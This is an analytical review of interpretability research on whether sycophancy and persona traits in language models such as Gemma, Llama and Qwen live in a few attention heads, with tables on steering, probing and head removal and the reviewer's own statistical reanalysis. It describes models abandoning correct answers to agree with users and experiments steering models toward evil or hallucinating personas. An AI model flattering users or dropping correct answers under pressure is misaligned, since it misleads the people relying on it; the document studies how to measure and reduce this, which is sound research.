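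Steering single layers of the residual stream or the MLPs sometimes lowered the rate too, but the effect didn't grow steadily with steering strength, and the text often got worse. Steering more MLP layers didn't help. In Llama, with α at −10, steering one MLP layer raised second-answer accuracy from 37.2% to 41.5%, while steering four lowered it to 36.0% and reduced first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5%. Some outputs became repetitive, such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

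The main comparison is below, with all figures in per cent.

| Intervention | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Gemma: second answer correct | Llama: sycophancy rate | Llama: second answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| System prompt | 40.7 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 48.2 |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 | 45.1 | 44.7 | 42.0 |
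| Probe direction, heads | 34.4 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 49.3 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 46.9 | 44.2 | 39.0 |

The main evidence for heads is that steering them lowers the sycophancy rate more than the other interventions do in both models. In Gemma, head steering is the only intervention that gets the rate below the unsteered 40.7%. In Llama, every intervention lowers the rate, including random vectors, but head steering lowers it much more than the probe directions for the MLP and the residual stream, which do about as well as random ones.

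The system prompt, which tells the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with a user who is wrong, is a strong alternative to head steering. In Llama, it brings second-answer accuracy to within about a point of head steering, although the sycophancy rate stays higher than with steering.

### The counts behind the percentages

Genadi and colleagues don't say how many questions they tested on. Nearly all of their percentages fit a test set of 164, which is a fifth of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, rounded up, but the row for MLP steering in Llama does not. If that size is right, one can reconstruct the counts from the percentages. Neither the reconstructed counts nor the significance tests that follow appear in the paper.

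| Questions out of 164 | Gemma, unsteered | Gemma, heads steered | Llama, unsteered | Llama, heads steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 86 | 90 | 85 | 84 |
| Right, then wrong | 35 | 31 | 44 | 21 |
| Wrong, then right | 19 | 29 | 20 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 70 | 88 | 61 | 81 |

The usual test for a difference between two proportions divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

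where p is the proportion in the two groups combined. For Gemma, p₁ is 35/86, p₂ is 31/90 and p is 66/176, so z = 0.063 / 0.073 = 0.86. A difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of 8. Llama's fall from 44/85 to 21/84 gives z = 3.6 and p = 0.0003, with an interval from 13 to 41 points.

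Steering Llama in a random direction also lowers its retraction rate, so it is fairer to compare the probe direction with the random one. Llama retracted in 38 of 89 cases with the random direction and 21 of 84 with the probe direction (p = 0.014). The same comparison for Gemma gives p = 0.15. Comparing Llama's head steering with the system prompt gives p = 0.07.

These tests treat the steered and unsteered runs as separate samples, although both use the same questions. A paired test would suit the design better, but it needs results for each question. The choice of k and α is probably a bigger problem, because the paper does not say which questions Genadi and colleagues used to make it. If they used the test questions, the best setting will look better than it is. With about 86 eligible questions, a single rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so picking the luckiest of several settings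 could account for much of Gemma's 6-point drop. But Gemma's results also show a trend across many steering strengths, which luck in one setting would not produce.

An experiment in an appendix comes closest to a fresh test. It keeps k and α from the main experiment but uses a different split of TruthfulQA, with another model, Qwen3-235B, as the judge. The table is headed "Sycophancy Rate", but its numbers make sense only as accuracies, because the text describes higher ones as improvements. Head steering raised Gemma's second-answer accuracy from 36.0% to 45.7%, close to the gain in the main experiment. Llama, which had the clear result in the main experiment with a gain of 12 points, rose only from 36.0% to 39.6%. One reason may be that Llama had less sycophancy to remove. Without steering, its accuracy fell by only 5 points between the first and second answers, compared with almost 15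 in the main experiment.

The reconstructed counts also suggest that steering does more than make the model repeat its first answer. If that were its only effect, the model would correct fewer of its own mistakes. Llama corrected 18 wrong answers with steering and 20 without, so it kept more right answers with little change in how many wrong ones it corrected. Gemma corrected 29 with steering and 19 without. These extra corrections account for ten of Gemma's 18 additional correct final answers, and the other eight are right answers that it kept. In Gemma, steering therefore seems to help at least as much by correcting wrong answers as by preventing the model from giving up right ones when the user objects.

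### Other questions, same objection

To see whether the heads matter beyond TruthfulQA, Genadi and colleagues applied the best setting for each model to parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The table gives sycophancy rates in per cent.

| Intervention | Gemma, MMLU | Gemma, ARC | Llama, MMLU | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 52.4 | 63.9 | 53.4 |
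| System prompt | 52.1 | 53.8 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Random direction, heads | 53.8 | 52.6 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| Probe direction, heads | 44.4 | 51.5 | 58.8 | 46.7 |

The rate fell in all four cases, by between 1 and 8 points, and each time by more than it did with a random push. This is good evidence that the directions don't depend on TruthfulQA's peculiar questions. But the drops are modest, and for Llama on MMLU the system prompt did slightly better. We also can't tell whether any single drop exceeds chance without knowing the sizes of the subsets. And testing on new questions doesn't show whether the same heads matter when the user applies pressure in another way.

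### How few heads, and why heads at all

Genadi and colleagues use the phrase "a sparse subset", but they don't report how many heads (k) they used for their main results. For a separate analysis of attention, they took the top 32 of Gemma's 272 heads, or 12%, which is a minority but more than a few.

There is no control for the choice of heads. The random baseline changes the direction of the push, so it tests whether the direction matters. A control for the choice of heads would push the same number of low-ranked heads along their own probe directions. If that worked nearly as well, the ranking would matter little. *Inference-Time Intervention* found that steering selected heads worked better than steering every head, but it tested truthfulness in a different model.

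The comparison between sites is also less direct than it looks in the table. Pushing head i by a vector δ adds δWᵢ to the residual stream, because the layer sums the contributions of its heads. Adding δWᵢ directly to the stream just after the layer's attention part would have the same effect on the rest of the model, so the residual stream can't be a worse place to push. The probe on the stream must have found a worse direction, or a push at one layer must have achieved less than pushes to heads spread over several layers. Head-level probes seem to offer a better way of finding directions that work.

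*Belief Without Justification* reports that editing one MLP weight matrix cut sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points in ten of eleven models, so weak results from one method of steering MLPs don't show that MLPs play no part in sycophancy.

### What the heads attend to

If certain heads carry information about the user's doubt forward, they should attend to the user's objection. Genadi and colleagues divided each conversation into the question, the first answer, the user's objection, the model's concession and the second answer. They then measured where heads attended while the model wrote the concession and the second answer. In Gemma, the 32 heads with the best probes concentrated their attention on the later part of the conversation, including the objection and the concession, while the 32 with the worst probes spread theirs more evenly.

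This pattern could arise because the heads carry information about the objection to the position where the model writes its answer. It could also arise because the heads favour recent tokens, since the objection and the concession are the most recent text. A probe on such heads could easily detect the words of an apology. One could distinguish the two explanations by replacing the objection with a neutral remark of similar length and checking whether the heads still attend to the remark.

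Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing the attention that the model pays to the objection. Steering can't directly change a steered head's own attention weights at the current token, because the head computes those weights before its output o, and steering changes only o. It can, however, offset the information the head has retrieved or alter what heads in later layers attend to.

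### Sycophancy and truthfulness

A model might give in to users less often because it has become more truthful in general. To check this, Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along the truthful direction from *Inference-Time Intervention*. Gemma's answers became more accurate both before and after the user's challenge, but the share of correct answers it abandoned hardly changed. Steering along the sycophancy direction lowered that share.

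They also compared the two sets of probes head by head. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A negative value makes sense because one direction points towards truth and the other towards giving in. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero, so a value of −0.22 means the traits are related, though far from opposite. Ten of the top 32 heads appear on both lists, while chance alone would give just under four.

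The separation between sycophancy and truthfulness is convincing in only one direction. Truthful steering did not affect sycophancy, but sycophancy steering did affect truthfulness. It made Gemma's second answers 11 points more accurate, and by the reconstructed counts, more than half of the extra correct answers were to questions it had first got wrong.

### Evidence from training and removing heads

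Genadi and colleagues never removed the heads they found, so their results address whether sycophancy can be read and steered there, but not whether it depends on those heads. Other work on sycophancy heads started from interventions.

Pinpoint tuning, a method from 2024, uses path patching to find the heads that affect sycophancy, knocks them out to check the result, and then fine-tunes only those heads. Only about 4% of heads had a significant effect on sycophancy, or about 41 in a model with 1,024 heads. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CAUSM*, credit the method with reducing sycophancy while preserving the model's other abilities, but consider it tied to the kind of prompt used to find the heads. Like successful steering, successful training of a few heads shows only that changing those heads is enough to alter the behaviour, since a trained head may do something that it never did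 before.

In the version that Li, Tang and colleagues reimplemented, the user says either "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" or "I do think that is true, are you sure?" The patching score compares how strongly the model favours a first word such as "Apologies" over one such as "Yes". A head that only helps to produce the apology would rank highly, even if the model then repeated its correct answer, as Gemma sometimes did after steering.

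*CAUSM* itself ranks heads in another way. Probes and patching score each head separately, which Li, Tang and colleagues criticise because heads do not act independently. They instead give every head a weight, freeze the rest of the model and fit all the weights together to minimise

L(opinion) + γ · |L(opinion) − L(altered opinion)|

L is the model's loss on the answer when the prompt contains a user's opinion. The second term, scaled by γ, penalises any change in this loss when the opinion changes. Training alternates between searching for the altered opinion that changes the loss most and adjusting the weights to reduce that change. The method then removes the heads with the largest weights. This is puzzling, because training that penalises sensitivity to the user's opinion should give large weights to heads worth keeping. However, the test of removing the heads doesn't depend on explaining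 this.

The model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model with 1,024 heads. After each TruthfulQA question, the user suggested or doubted a right or wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". The table shows the average percentage of truthful answers across these conditions and the percentage in the worst condition.

| Intervention | Heads removed | Average | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
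| None | 0 | 40.15 | 23.21 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0 | 42.82 | 22.71 |
| Removing heads ranked by probe | 16 | 44.73 | 23.80 |
| Removing heads ranked by path patching | 12 | 45.71 | 25.38 |
| Removing heads ranked by *CAUSM* | 10 | 47.15 | 30.95 |

Removing ten heads, about 1% of the model, raised accuracy by 7 points on average and by almost 8 in the worst condition. This is stronger evidence for the view than steering, because removal adds nothing to the model. The set of heads worth removing also appears to be small, since accuracy fell under all three rankings once more than about 32 were removed. A gentler version of the method, which adjusts the outputs of 48 heads instead of removing any, reached 48.09%, less than a point higher than removal.

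The probe row counts somewhat against the ranking by Genadi and colleagues, which uses the same kind of score. Removing the 16 heads with the best probes raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average but by only 0.6 points in the worst condition, where resistance to the user's opinion presumably matters most. This doesn't refute their ranking, because the probes, prompts and model all differ from theirs. It does show that the heads where a probe can detect a trait need not be the heads whose removal weakens it.

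Removing the ten heads that Li, Tang and colleagues chose using stated opinions also helped when the user instead objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Final accuracy rose from 37.80% to 41.85% on TruthfulQA, from 54.55% to 63.21% on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), and from 29.55% to 53.94% on MMLU. The Gemma and Llama experiments lack this check across phrasings. Removing the heads found by path patching, which were selected with "are you sure?" prompts, gave slightly higher accuracy on TruthfulQA, at 42.07%, and lower accuracy on the other two. In Qwen-7B-Chat, an Alibaba model, removing 12 heads raised average truthfulness from 40.59% to 45.35%, although MMLU accuracy after the objection fell from 58.5% to 56.0%.

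None of these comparisons includes the removal of ten random heads. This matters because removing even low-weight heads reduces the effect of the user's opinion on the model's answer. In an appendix, Li, Tang and colleagues sorted Llama-2's heads by weight into 128 groups of eight, removed one group at a time, and measured how much this reduced the opinion's effect on the log-probability of the sycophantic answer. The reduction was about 0.06 to 0.07 for the highest-weight groups and still about 0.03 to 0.045 for the lowest-weight groups.

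The paper calls the bottom groups' contribution minimal, but it is about half that of the top groups. If the groups in between had intermediate effects and the effects added up, the top ten groups, with 8% of the heads, would account for only about a tenth of the total. Perhaps disturbing any eight heads damages the model enough to weaken the influence of an opinion, in which case part of the gain from the top ten groups may come from general damage. Or perhaps most heads contribute a little to the trait.

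## The case for a few heads: persona and style

Izawa and colleagues report that three attention heads, all in one layer, control persona and style in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 heads. They report that another three do so in Llama-3.1-8B, and they call both sets Style Modulation Heads.

Adding a persona direction to the residual stream makes a model express the persona, but adding it strongly also ruins the text. In one example from Izawa and colleagues, a user asks Qwen how to recycle household items, and the system prompt calls for humour. With the prompt alone, the reply compares plastic bottles to old friends from kindergarten, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gives it 88 out of 100 for humour and 78 for coherence. Adding the humour direction at strength 1 raises humour only to 91 and cuts coherence to 46. At strength 2.5, the reply turns into strings of "like, like, like" and scores 56 for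 humour and 0.3 for coherence. Izawa and colleagues suspected that adding the direction to the stream also amplified unrelated information, and they expected less damage from intervening where the persona first appears.

### From six personas to three heads

The personas are evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist who expects effort to fail. For each, Izawa and colleagues used the contrasting system prompts described earlier to compute a trait vector at the input and output of the attention part and the MLP in every layer. They measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different depths.

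The vector's direction in the residual stream drifts gradually in the early layers. It turns sharply when the attention output of layer 20 (in Qwen) or layer 14 (in Llama) is added, then stays nearly fixed through the last layer. The sharp turn means that this attention output was large compared with the persona difference already present. For example, if the difference is (3, 0) before the layer and the layer adds (0, 6), the sum is (3, 6), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the original. If a later layer adds (1, 0), the sum becomes (4, 6), which has a cosine of 0.99 with (3, 6).

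The turn might have nothing to do with persona, since a model could reorganise all its activations at a certain depth. To check, Izawa and colleagues averaged activations over the answers to 1,000 ordinary questions. In Llama, these averages show no sharp turn at layer 14. In Qwen, they show a weaker version of the persona pattern, so the evidence that the turn is specific to persona is less clear there.

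A second check steered the models under the neutral prompts by adding 2.5 times its trait vector to the output of each attention block and each MLP in turn. Steering the attention output raised the traits substantially at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, except that layer 19 worked best for hallucination in Qwen. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

Within the chosen layer, they ranked heads by contribution score. Heads 3, 5 and 28 stood out in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama, for every persona they tested. Ranking by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, picks out the same heads, so these heads don't rank highly merely because they write large vectors.

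Izawa and colleagues also steered each head in the layer separately. Steering any of the top three heads raised the trait scores, and heads with higher contribution scores tended to produce larger gains. Genadi and colleagues did not run this control, a comparison with low-ranked heads, for sycophancy. However, Izawa and colleagues used a steering strength of 7.5, which adds 7.5 times the average change that the system prompt makes to a head's output. We can therefore infer little from this result about how much of the persona these heads supply in ordinary use.

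The three heads may also draw on fewer than three sets of keys and values, in which case some of them could be passing on much the same information. In Qwen, each group of seven neighbouring heads shares one set, and heads 3 and 5 are in the same group. The three heads that Izawa and colleagues used for hallucination (8, 9 and 11, in layer 19) also share a group. In Llama, where each group has four heads, heads 30 and 32 are in the same group if the numbering starts at 1. The numbering contains an error, however, because one list for Llama includes both head 0 and head 32, and a layer of 32 heads can't have both.

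### How many heads, in how many layers

To test whether the persona depends on these heads, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen the persona prompts and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then in layer 15 and then in layer 19. Trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady. Removing the top heads of layers 24 and 18, where steering had done little, barely changed the traits. Results were similar in Llama. Removing random heads from Qwen also had little effect, but there is no such control for Llama.

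This is stronger evidence than steering, but it involves more than three heads. Izawa and colleagues attribute the fall to the top heads of all three layers. If they removed three from each, they removed nine, which is still only about 1% of the model's heads. But the headline claim holds only if nearly all of the fall comes from the first three. They chose layers 15 and 19 because steering there had also raised the traits, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that steering worked substantially only at layer 20. Abolishing a trait took more heads than producing it, which is a sign of redundancy, as in the earlier four-head example.

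The contrast with layers 24 and 18 is also weaker than it looks. Izawa and colleagues seem to have removed the heads cumulatively, with those two layers last. If so, most of the trait had already gone before they reached those layers, leaving little for the last removals to change. Removing those heads from the intact model would be a fairer comparison.

Another worry is that, because the persona comes from an instruction, removing heads that help the model follow any instruction would also lower the trait score. IFEval helps check this by measuring how well a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. In Llama, the IFEval score stayed steady throughout the sequence. In Qwen, it stayed steady for layers 20 and 15, but Izawa and colleagues don't claim the same for layer 19. So at least the first heads on the list do something more specific than following instructions.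 The steady MMLU accuracy is weaker evidence, because in their steering experiments on the residual stream, it stayed within 0.5% of normal for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

The ranking also can't show that the important heads are all in the same layer, because it compares heads only within a layer. *LocUS* (2026), a proposal for choosing heads automatically, describes the method as head selection inside a single layer. The choice of one layer for nearly all personas is also open to doubt. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) controls personas in the same Qwen model by rescaling part of a whole layer's activations, and picks the best layer for each persona separately.

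An alternative is to rank the heads of all layers together by their effect on the reply. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, did this for a style that resembles a persona, with a system prompt that asks for either verse or prose. They patched each head's output from the verse run into the prose run and calculated

effect = log p(verse reply) − log p(prose reply)

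where both probabilities come from the patched model. Because the replies are long, a head can score highly for its influence on the whole text instead of on one telltale word. The method then steers the top k per cent of heads.

In three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters, steering heads chosen this way worked better than steering heads chosen at random or with probes. This supports the idea that a small share of heads can control style. But the smallest share Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried was 1%, or about 15 heads in these models. Adding more heads improved the results up to a point that depended on the task. Their search did not restrict the heads to one layer.

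### Five places to push

To test whether steering the three heads changes the persona more and does less damage, Izawa and colleagues compared five sites in the same layer: the residual stream after the MLP, the residual stream after attention, the attention output before it joins the stream, the three heads, and the three heads together with heads whose differences point against the layer's total. They steered both to add a persona under a neutral prompt and to suppress one specified in the prompt.

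A given strength means something different at each site, so they tried 11 or more strengths at each and compared the trait scores that each site could reach while the text stayed coherent. For every coherence level c from 80 upwards, they took the best trait score t(c) available at that level or higher. The site's score is the average of these values:

score = (1 / (c_max − 80)) ∫ t(c) dc, from c = 80 to c_max

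Here c_max is the highest coherence that all five sites can reach. If a site's best trait score is 60 for coherence levels from 80 to 90 and 30 for levels from 90 to 95, its score is (10 × 60 + 5 × 30) / 15 = 50.

The three heads had the best score in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen, including one three-way tie, and in 9 of 12 in Llama. The table shows four of the 24 conditions. In the last column, a higher number means more successful suppression.

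| Site | Qwen: add humour | Qwen: add evil | Llama: add evil | Llama: suppress evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after MLP | 17.8 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 43.8 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 22.3 | 41.4 | 78.8 |
| Attention output | 28.9 | 25.8 | 23.0 | 91.1 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 18.2 | 29.4 | 99.9 |
| Three heads and opposing heads | 41.1 | 22.8 | 12.9 | 13.2 |

For humour, steering the heads scored about twice as high as steering the residual stream or the whole attention output. The exceptions to this advantage all involve adding a harmful trait. In Llama, steering the residual stream after attention worked better for evil and hallucination, and about equally well for sycophancy (31.5 against 31.4 for the heads). In Qwen, steering the heads ranked fourth out of five for evil.

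Izawa and colleagues suggest that harmful replies involve more than style and depend on wider circuits, which partly overlap with those for facts and instructions. They base this on capability tests, in which steering the residual stream towards harmful traits sometimes did less damage than steering the heads. Another possible reason is that a model trained to refuse malicious requests may keep refusing even when heads that set its tone are steered the other way. For hallucination, the scoring is also a problem, because the judge is instructed to give the top coherence mark only to answers without hallucinations. Successful steering towards that trait therefore lowers the coherence score almost by definition.

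The ranking of sites for evil is also unstable. In an appendix, Izawa and colleagues recalculate the scores from the lower edge of the results instead of the upper. In Llama, the stream's score for adding evil drops from 41.4 to 4.7, and the heads rank first with 6.1. The heads keep their advantage for humour, scoring 40.8 in Qwen against 13.3 for the next best site. So there is good evidence that these heads are useful for controlling tone, but little evidence about which site works best for making a model malicious.

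For Llama, the choice of layer may have favoured the heads. All five sites were in layer 14, where pushing the attention output works best. Izawa and colleagues used layer 16 in their earlier experiments on the stream because previous work had found it most effective, so the stream might have scored higher there. The heads did even better on Qwen, where this objection hardly applies because both choices are layer 20 for every persona except hallucination.

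Because the sites share a layer, we can say exactly what differs between steering the attention output and steering the heads. Write uᵢ for the difference that head i makes to the stream. Steering Qwen's whole attention output at strength α adds

α(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₈)

to the stream, while steering the three heads adds

α(u₃ + u₅ + u₂₈)

at the same point. The comparison is therefore between two directions at one place. Leaving out the other 25 terms gives a cleaner direction, which fits the idea that the full vector contains noise. But, as with sycophancy, adding the same sum directly to the stream would work equally well, so the experiment does not show that heads are a better place to intervene.

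Heads outside the three also influence persona. In Llama, steering two opposing heads along with the three cut the score for suppressing evil from 99.9 to 13.2. Izawa and colleagues had hoped that the opposing heads would help keep the text coherent. But an opposing head's difference points against the layer's total, so steering it along its own trait vector partly cancels the effect of steering the three.

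A language model judge assigned all these scores. Three people who compared pairs of replies agreed with it 93% of the time on traits and 92% on coherence. The pairs were easy, though, with one reply scoring above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. This agreement therefore supports large differences, such as the one for humour, but not gaps of a few points.

### A shared channel

The same three heads are used for evil, humour and defeatism. Izawa and colleagues take this as evidence of heads dedicated to persona and style. But because the heads are the same each time, the choice of heads can't determine which persona appears. Only the vectors they write can differ. Each head outputs 128 numbers, enough for separate humour and evil directions, but those numbers are a weighted average of values from other tokens, and earlier layers have already shaped those values.

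Izawa and colleagues write in a conference poster that "only 2-3 heads create persona/style information", but "create" may be too strong. Every prompt that asks for a persona opens with a line such as "You are a Humorous assistant", and every neutral prompt opens with "You are a helpful assistant". Suppose that layers 1 to 19 turn this line into a vector representing joking, and that heads 3, 5 and 28 copy the vector to each token of the reply. These heads would then score highly, steering them would affect the persona, and removing them would weaken it. But the earlier layers would have interpreted the instruction, and later MLPs would still have to turn "joking" into a joke about recycling. The results fit this account as well as they fit the claim that the heads create the persona information.

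Jain and colleagues found a head that may work this way. Its output changes by almost the same amount for three kinds of sycophantic persona, and its attention to the part of the prompt that describes the persona rises by 22 to 23 percentage points. They call it the closest thing to a general "engage with this persona" gate among the heads, but warn that attention patterns do not establish cause. The head with the largest shift in attention had no causal effect on the persona.

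Some evidence suggests that the heads are partly specialised. The head with the strongest effect of the three varies by persona, and hallucination in Qwen uses different heads in another layer. This would be surprising if the heads were interchangeable relays.

Studying a persona that the model acquired in training, rather than from a system prompt, could help separate the two accounts. Removing the three heads should weaken such a persona if they produce personas in general, but should have less effect if they pass on instructions. No one appears to have tried this with Izawa and colleagues' heads, but a forum post, *function vectors as a model diffing tool*, describes a related search in a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The search covered 1,008 components and selected 17 heads across layers 12 to 19. This suggests that a trained persona may involve more heads and more layers than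 one set by a prompt, but it does not contradict Izawa and colleagues' result, because the tests used only a few dozen questions and a different method.

The same question applies to the sycophancy results. Izawa and colleagues' prompts tell the model to flatter the user and agree with everything, and the judge scores the reply for praise and agreement. Steering the three heads suppressed this behaviour very well in both models, with scores above 91. But a model that no longer follows an instruction to flatter might still drop a correct answer when a user objects, which is what the retraction experiments measured.

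### Larger models

Izawa and colleagues repeated the analysis on two larger models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both contain heads with high contribution scores, and steering some of them raises the traits, but neither model has one layer that stands out. In Gemma, steering the attention output is effective in layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the persona vector turns sharply several times, at depths that depend on the trait. In Qwen3, layers 27, 32 and 39 are effective, the best one varies by trait, and the persona vector never turns sharply. The contribution score also predicts the effect of steering less well in Qwen3.

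They offer two explanations. A larger model has more capacity, so a function may not have to fit into one layer. The other possible cause is Gemma's architecture, which normalises activations both before and after each part of a layer and mixes two kinds of attention.

The number of attention heads in each model doesn't fit the capacity explanation well. Gemma-3-12B has 768 heads (48 layers of 16), slightly fewer than the 784 in Qwen2.5-7B, although Gemma's heads are twice as wide. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, with many alternative MLPs in each layer, only a few of which are used for each token. Most of its 30 billion parameters are in those MLPs, so its total size is a poor guide to its attention heads. The two larger models are also deeper, with 48 layers each compared with 28 and 32 in the smaller ones, and work that one layer does in a shallow model could take several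 in a deeper one. With only four models, which differ in size, depth and design, we can't separate these possibilities.

The difference between small and large models may also be a matter of degree. In Qwen2.5-7B, removal already involved layers 15 and 19 as well as 20, and one of the six personas peaked in layer 19. A method that looks for the single best layer will find one in any model, and the other layers are easy to overlook unless their effects are about as large.

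In Gemma, there is also little practical reason to steer only selected heads. Steering the whole attention output left coherence intact even when the trait score was at its maximum, so being more selective would have little benefit.

Successful steering in six of Gemma's layers also doesn't show that all six normally produce the persona. Each might carry part of it or a copy of it. Or perhaps only one matters in ordinary use, and the later layers respond to a persona vector wherever it enters the stream. Removing the top heads of each layer separately and then together would help distinguish these cases, but Izawa and colleagues report removal experiments only for the two smaller models.

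## The case for distribution: redundant and overlapping heads

Jain and colleagues looked for sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google chat model with 672 heads in 42 layers. They concluded that sycophancy takes several forms, which use largely the same heads, and that even the most important heads account for only a small part of what the model does. This is nearly the opposite of what Genadi and Izawa and their colleagues concluded.

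### Three ways of agreeing

Jain and colleagues wrote three system prompts, each describing a person with a different "mode" of agreeing with others. In the warm mode, the person values harmony and closeness. In the ingratiating mode, the person uses charm to win approval, and in the conflict-avoidant mode, the person fears the backlash that disagreement might bring. A fourth, neutral prompt describes a balanced person who responds honestly. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to generate 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager who wants a sign-off on a reporting method that produces misleading results. They ran each situation under all four prompts, for a total of 3,792 runs. For each run, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in six layers and subtracted the neutral run's activation for the same situation.

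The replies are hard to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini, now used as the judge, gave the three modes average sycophancy scores between 0.87 and 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for the neutral prompt. It correctly identified which of five prompts (these four and one that forbids flattery) had produced a reply 57.8% of the time.

Inside the model, by contrast, a linear probe separates the modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. Layer 14 is the first layer that Jain and colleagues examined, so the separation may begin much earlier. The separation is unsurprising, because the system prompts use different words and heads can carry traces of those words to the last token.

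To rule this out, they wrote 80 scenarios with no persona prompt, in which only the situation invites a particular kind of agreement. A new probe trained on these reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each kind of agreement had its own type of scenario: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion, or a hostile counterpart. A probe could therefore do well by detecting hostility in the scenario, regardless of how the model was about to reply. Applying the probe trained on persona prompts to the new scenarios gives better evidence. After both data sets were rescaled, that probe reached 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, compared with 33% for guessing, which suggests that the two settings overlap only in part.

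### Few directions, many heads

Jain and colleagues then tested how much of each mode a few directions carry. At layer 18, they took the eight directions that best describe how a mode's runs differ from the neutral runs, and added the mode's average difference along those directions to a neutral run. At layer 22, they did the reverse and removed 32 such directions from runs with the persona prompt.

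| Mode | Share of the shift recovered by inserting 8 directions (mean ± standard deviation) | Effect of removing 32 directions, as a share of the layer's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 6.3% |
| Ingratiating | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Conflict-avoidant | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 1.2% |

Only the ingratiating result is steady. For the other two modes, the effect in individual situations ranges from well below zero to several times the full shift. The conflict-avoidant average also varies from 0.12 to 1.53 depending on how many directions Jain and colleagues insert, and they call it unreliable.

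They also draw their main lesson from the ingratiating mode. They recovered nearly the whole shift with its eight directions but found no head that matters specifically to this mode. They argue that a compact representation can come from computation spread over many shared components.

Many heads can together produce a trait that occupies a single direction, because their outputs are summed. Suppose that 50 heads each write (0.02, 0) to the stream when the model is prompted for charm. Together they write (1, 0). A probe can detect the trait along that direction, and adding (1, 0) to a neutral run reproduces it, but deleting any one head still leaves (0.98, 0). One head can also write along many directions, as Izawa and colleagues' three heads seem to do for their personas. We can therefore infer little about how many heads produce a trait from how many directions it needs.

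The small effects of removal are weaker evidence for distribution. Jain and colleagues attribute them to redundancy, meaning that the residual stream also holds the mode in other directions. But they removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token. The persona prompt was still in the context, so heads in later layers could attend to it and write the same information again.

One of their own results fits this explanation. After they removed ten directions at layer 18, a probe still identified neutral runs perfectly, but it identified the three modes only 29% to 41% of the time, where chance is 33%. The last token apparently held almost no linearly readable information about which mode was active. Yet removing even 32 directions at that layer changed the output by no more than 0.25% of the layer's effect. Removing the directions at every layer would show whether later heads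 had restored the missing information.

### What counts as a small effect

The percentages for removal depend on a yardstick that makes almost any effect look small. Jain and colleagues measure change with the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. They compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after a removal, and for directions they calculate

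necessity = (KL_removed − KL_random) / (KL_layer − KL_random)

KL_random is the effect of removing random directions, and KL_layer is the effect of setting the whole layer's output to zero. Zeroing a layer damages grammar and topic along with the persona, so a model that completely lost its persona and nothing else would score far below 1.

We can estimate how far below from other figures in the paper. Jain and colleagues report that removing the ten most important heads at once had 1.6% to 4.4% of the full-layer effect. Dividing the measured KL by those percentages gives the KL for the whole layer. They also report how far each persona prompt alone shifts the next-token probabilities from those of the neutral prompt, read from the stream at layer 40, near the end of the model. The last column of the table and the comparison that follows are not in the paper.

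| Mode | KL between persona and neutral prompt | KL after removing ten heads | KL after zeroing the layer (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.11 | 0.070 | 1.6 |
| Ingratiating | 0.10 | 0.052 | 3.2 |
| Conflict-avoidant | 0.05 | 0.061 | 3.6 |

On the paper's scale, a change as large as the persona prompt's whole effect would measure only about 7%, 3% and 1.4% for the three modes. Removing the ten heads produced changes of 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.7%, at least half as large as the prompt's effect in each mode. That could equally be read as evidence for concentration.

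These figures don't show whether a model without the ten heads would flatter less. KL measures how far removing the heads shifted the output, but not whether it shifted towards the neutral reply. It was also measured only on the first token of the reply, and most of a persona shows up later. Judging full replies after removing the heads would answer the question.

The search for specialised heads found that 26 of 96 were at least 1.5 times as disruptive for the warm mode as for the average of the other two, and that none were selective for either of the others. But the warm mode may just be more sensitive to small disturbances. The single effects of the top ten heads, a mixed list, add up to 0.072 for the warm mode and an average of 0.041 for the other two, a ratio of 1.7, which also passes the 1.5 threshold. A fairer test would divide each head's effect by the typical effect of a head in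 that mode.

The 96 heads also come from only six of the model's 42 layers. The search would have missed a head dedicated to ingratiation in layer 20, and nearly everything Izawa and colleagues' method found was in one layer.

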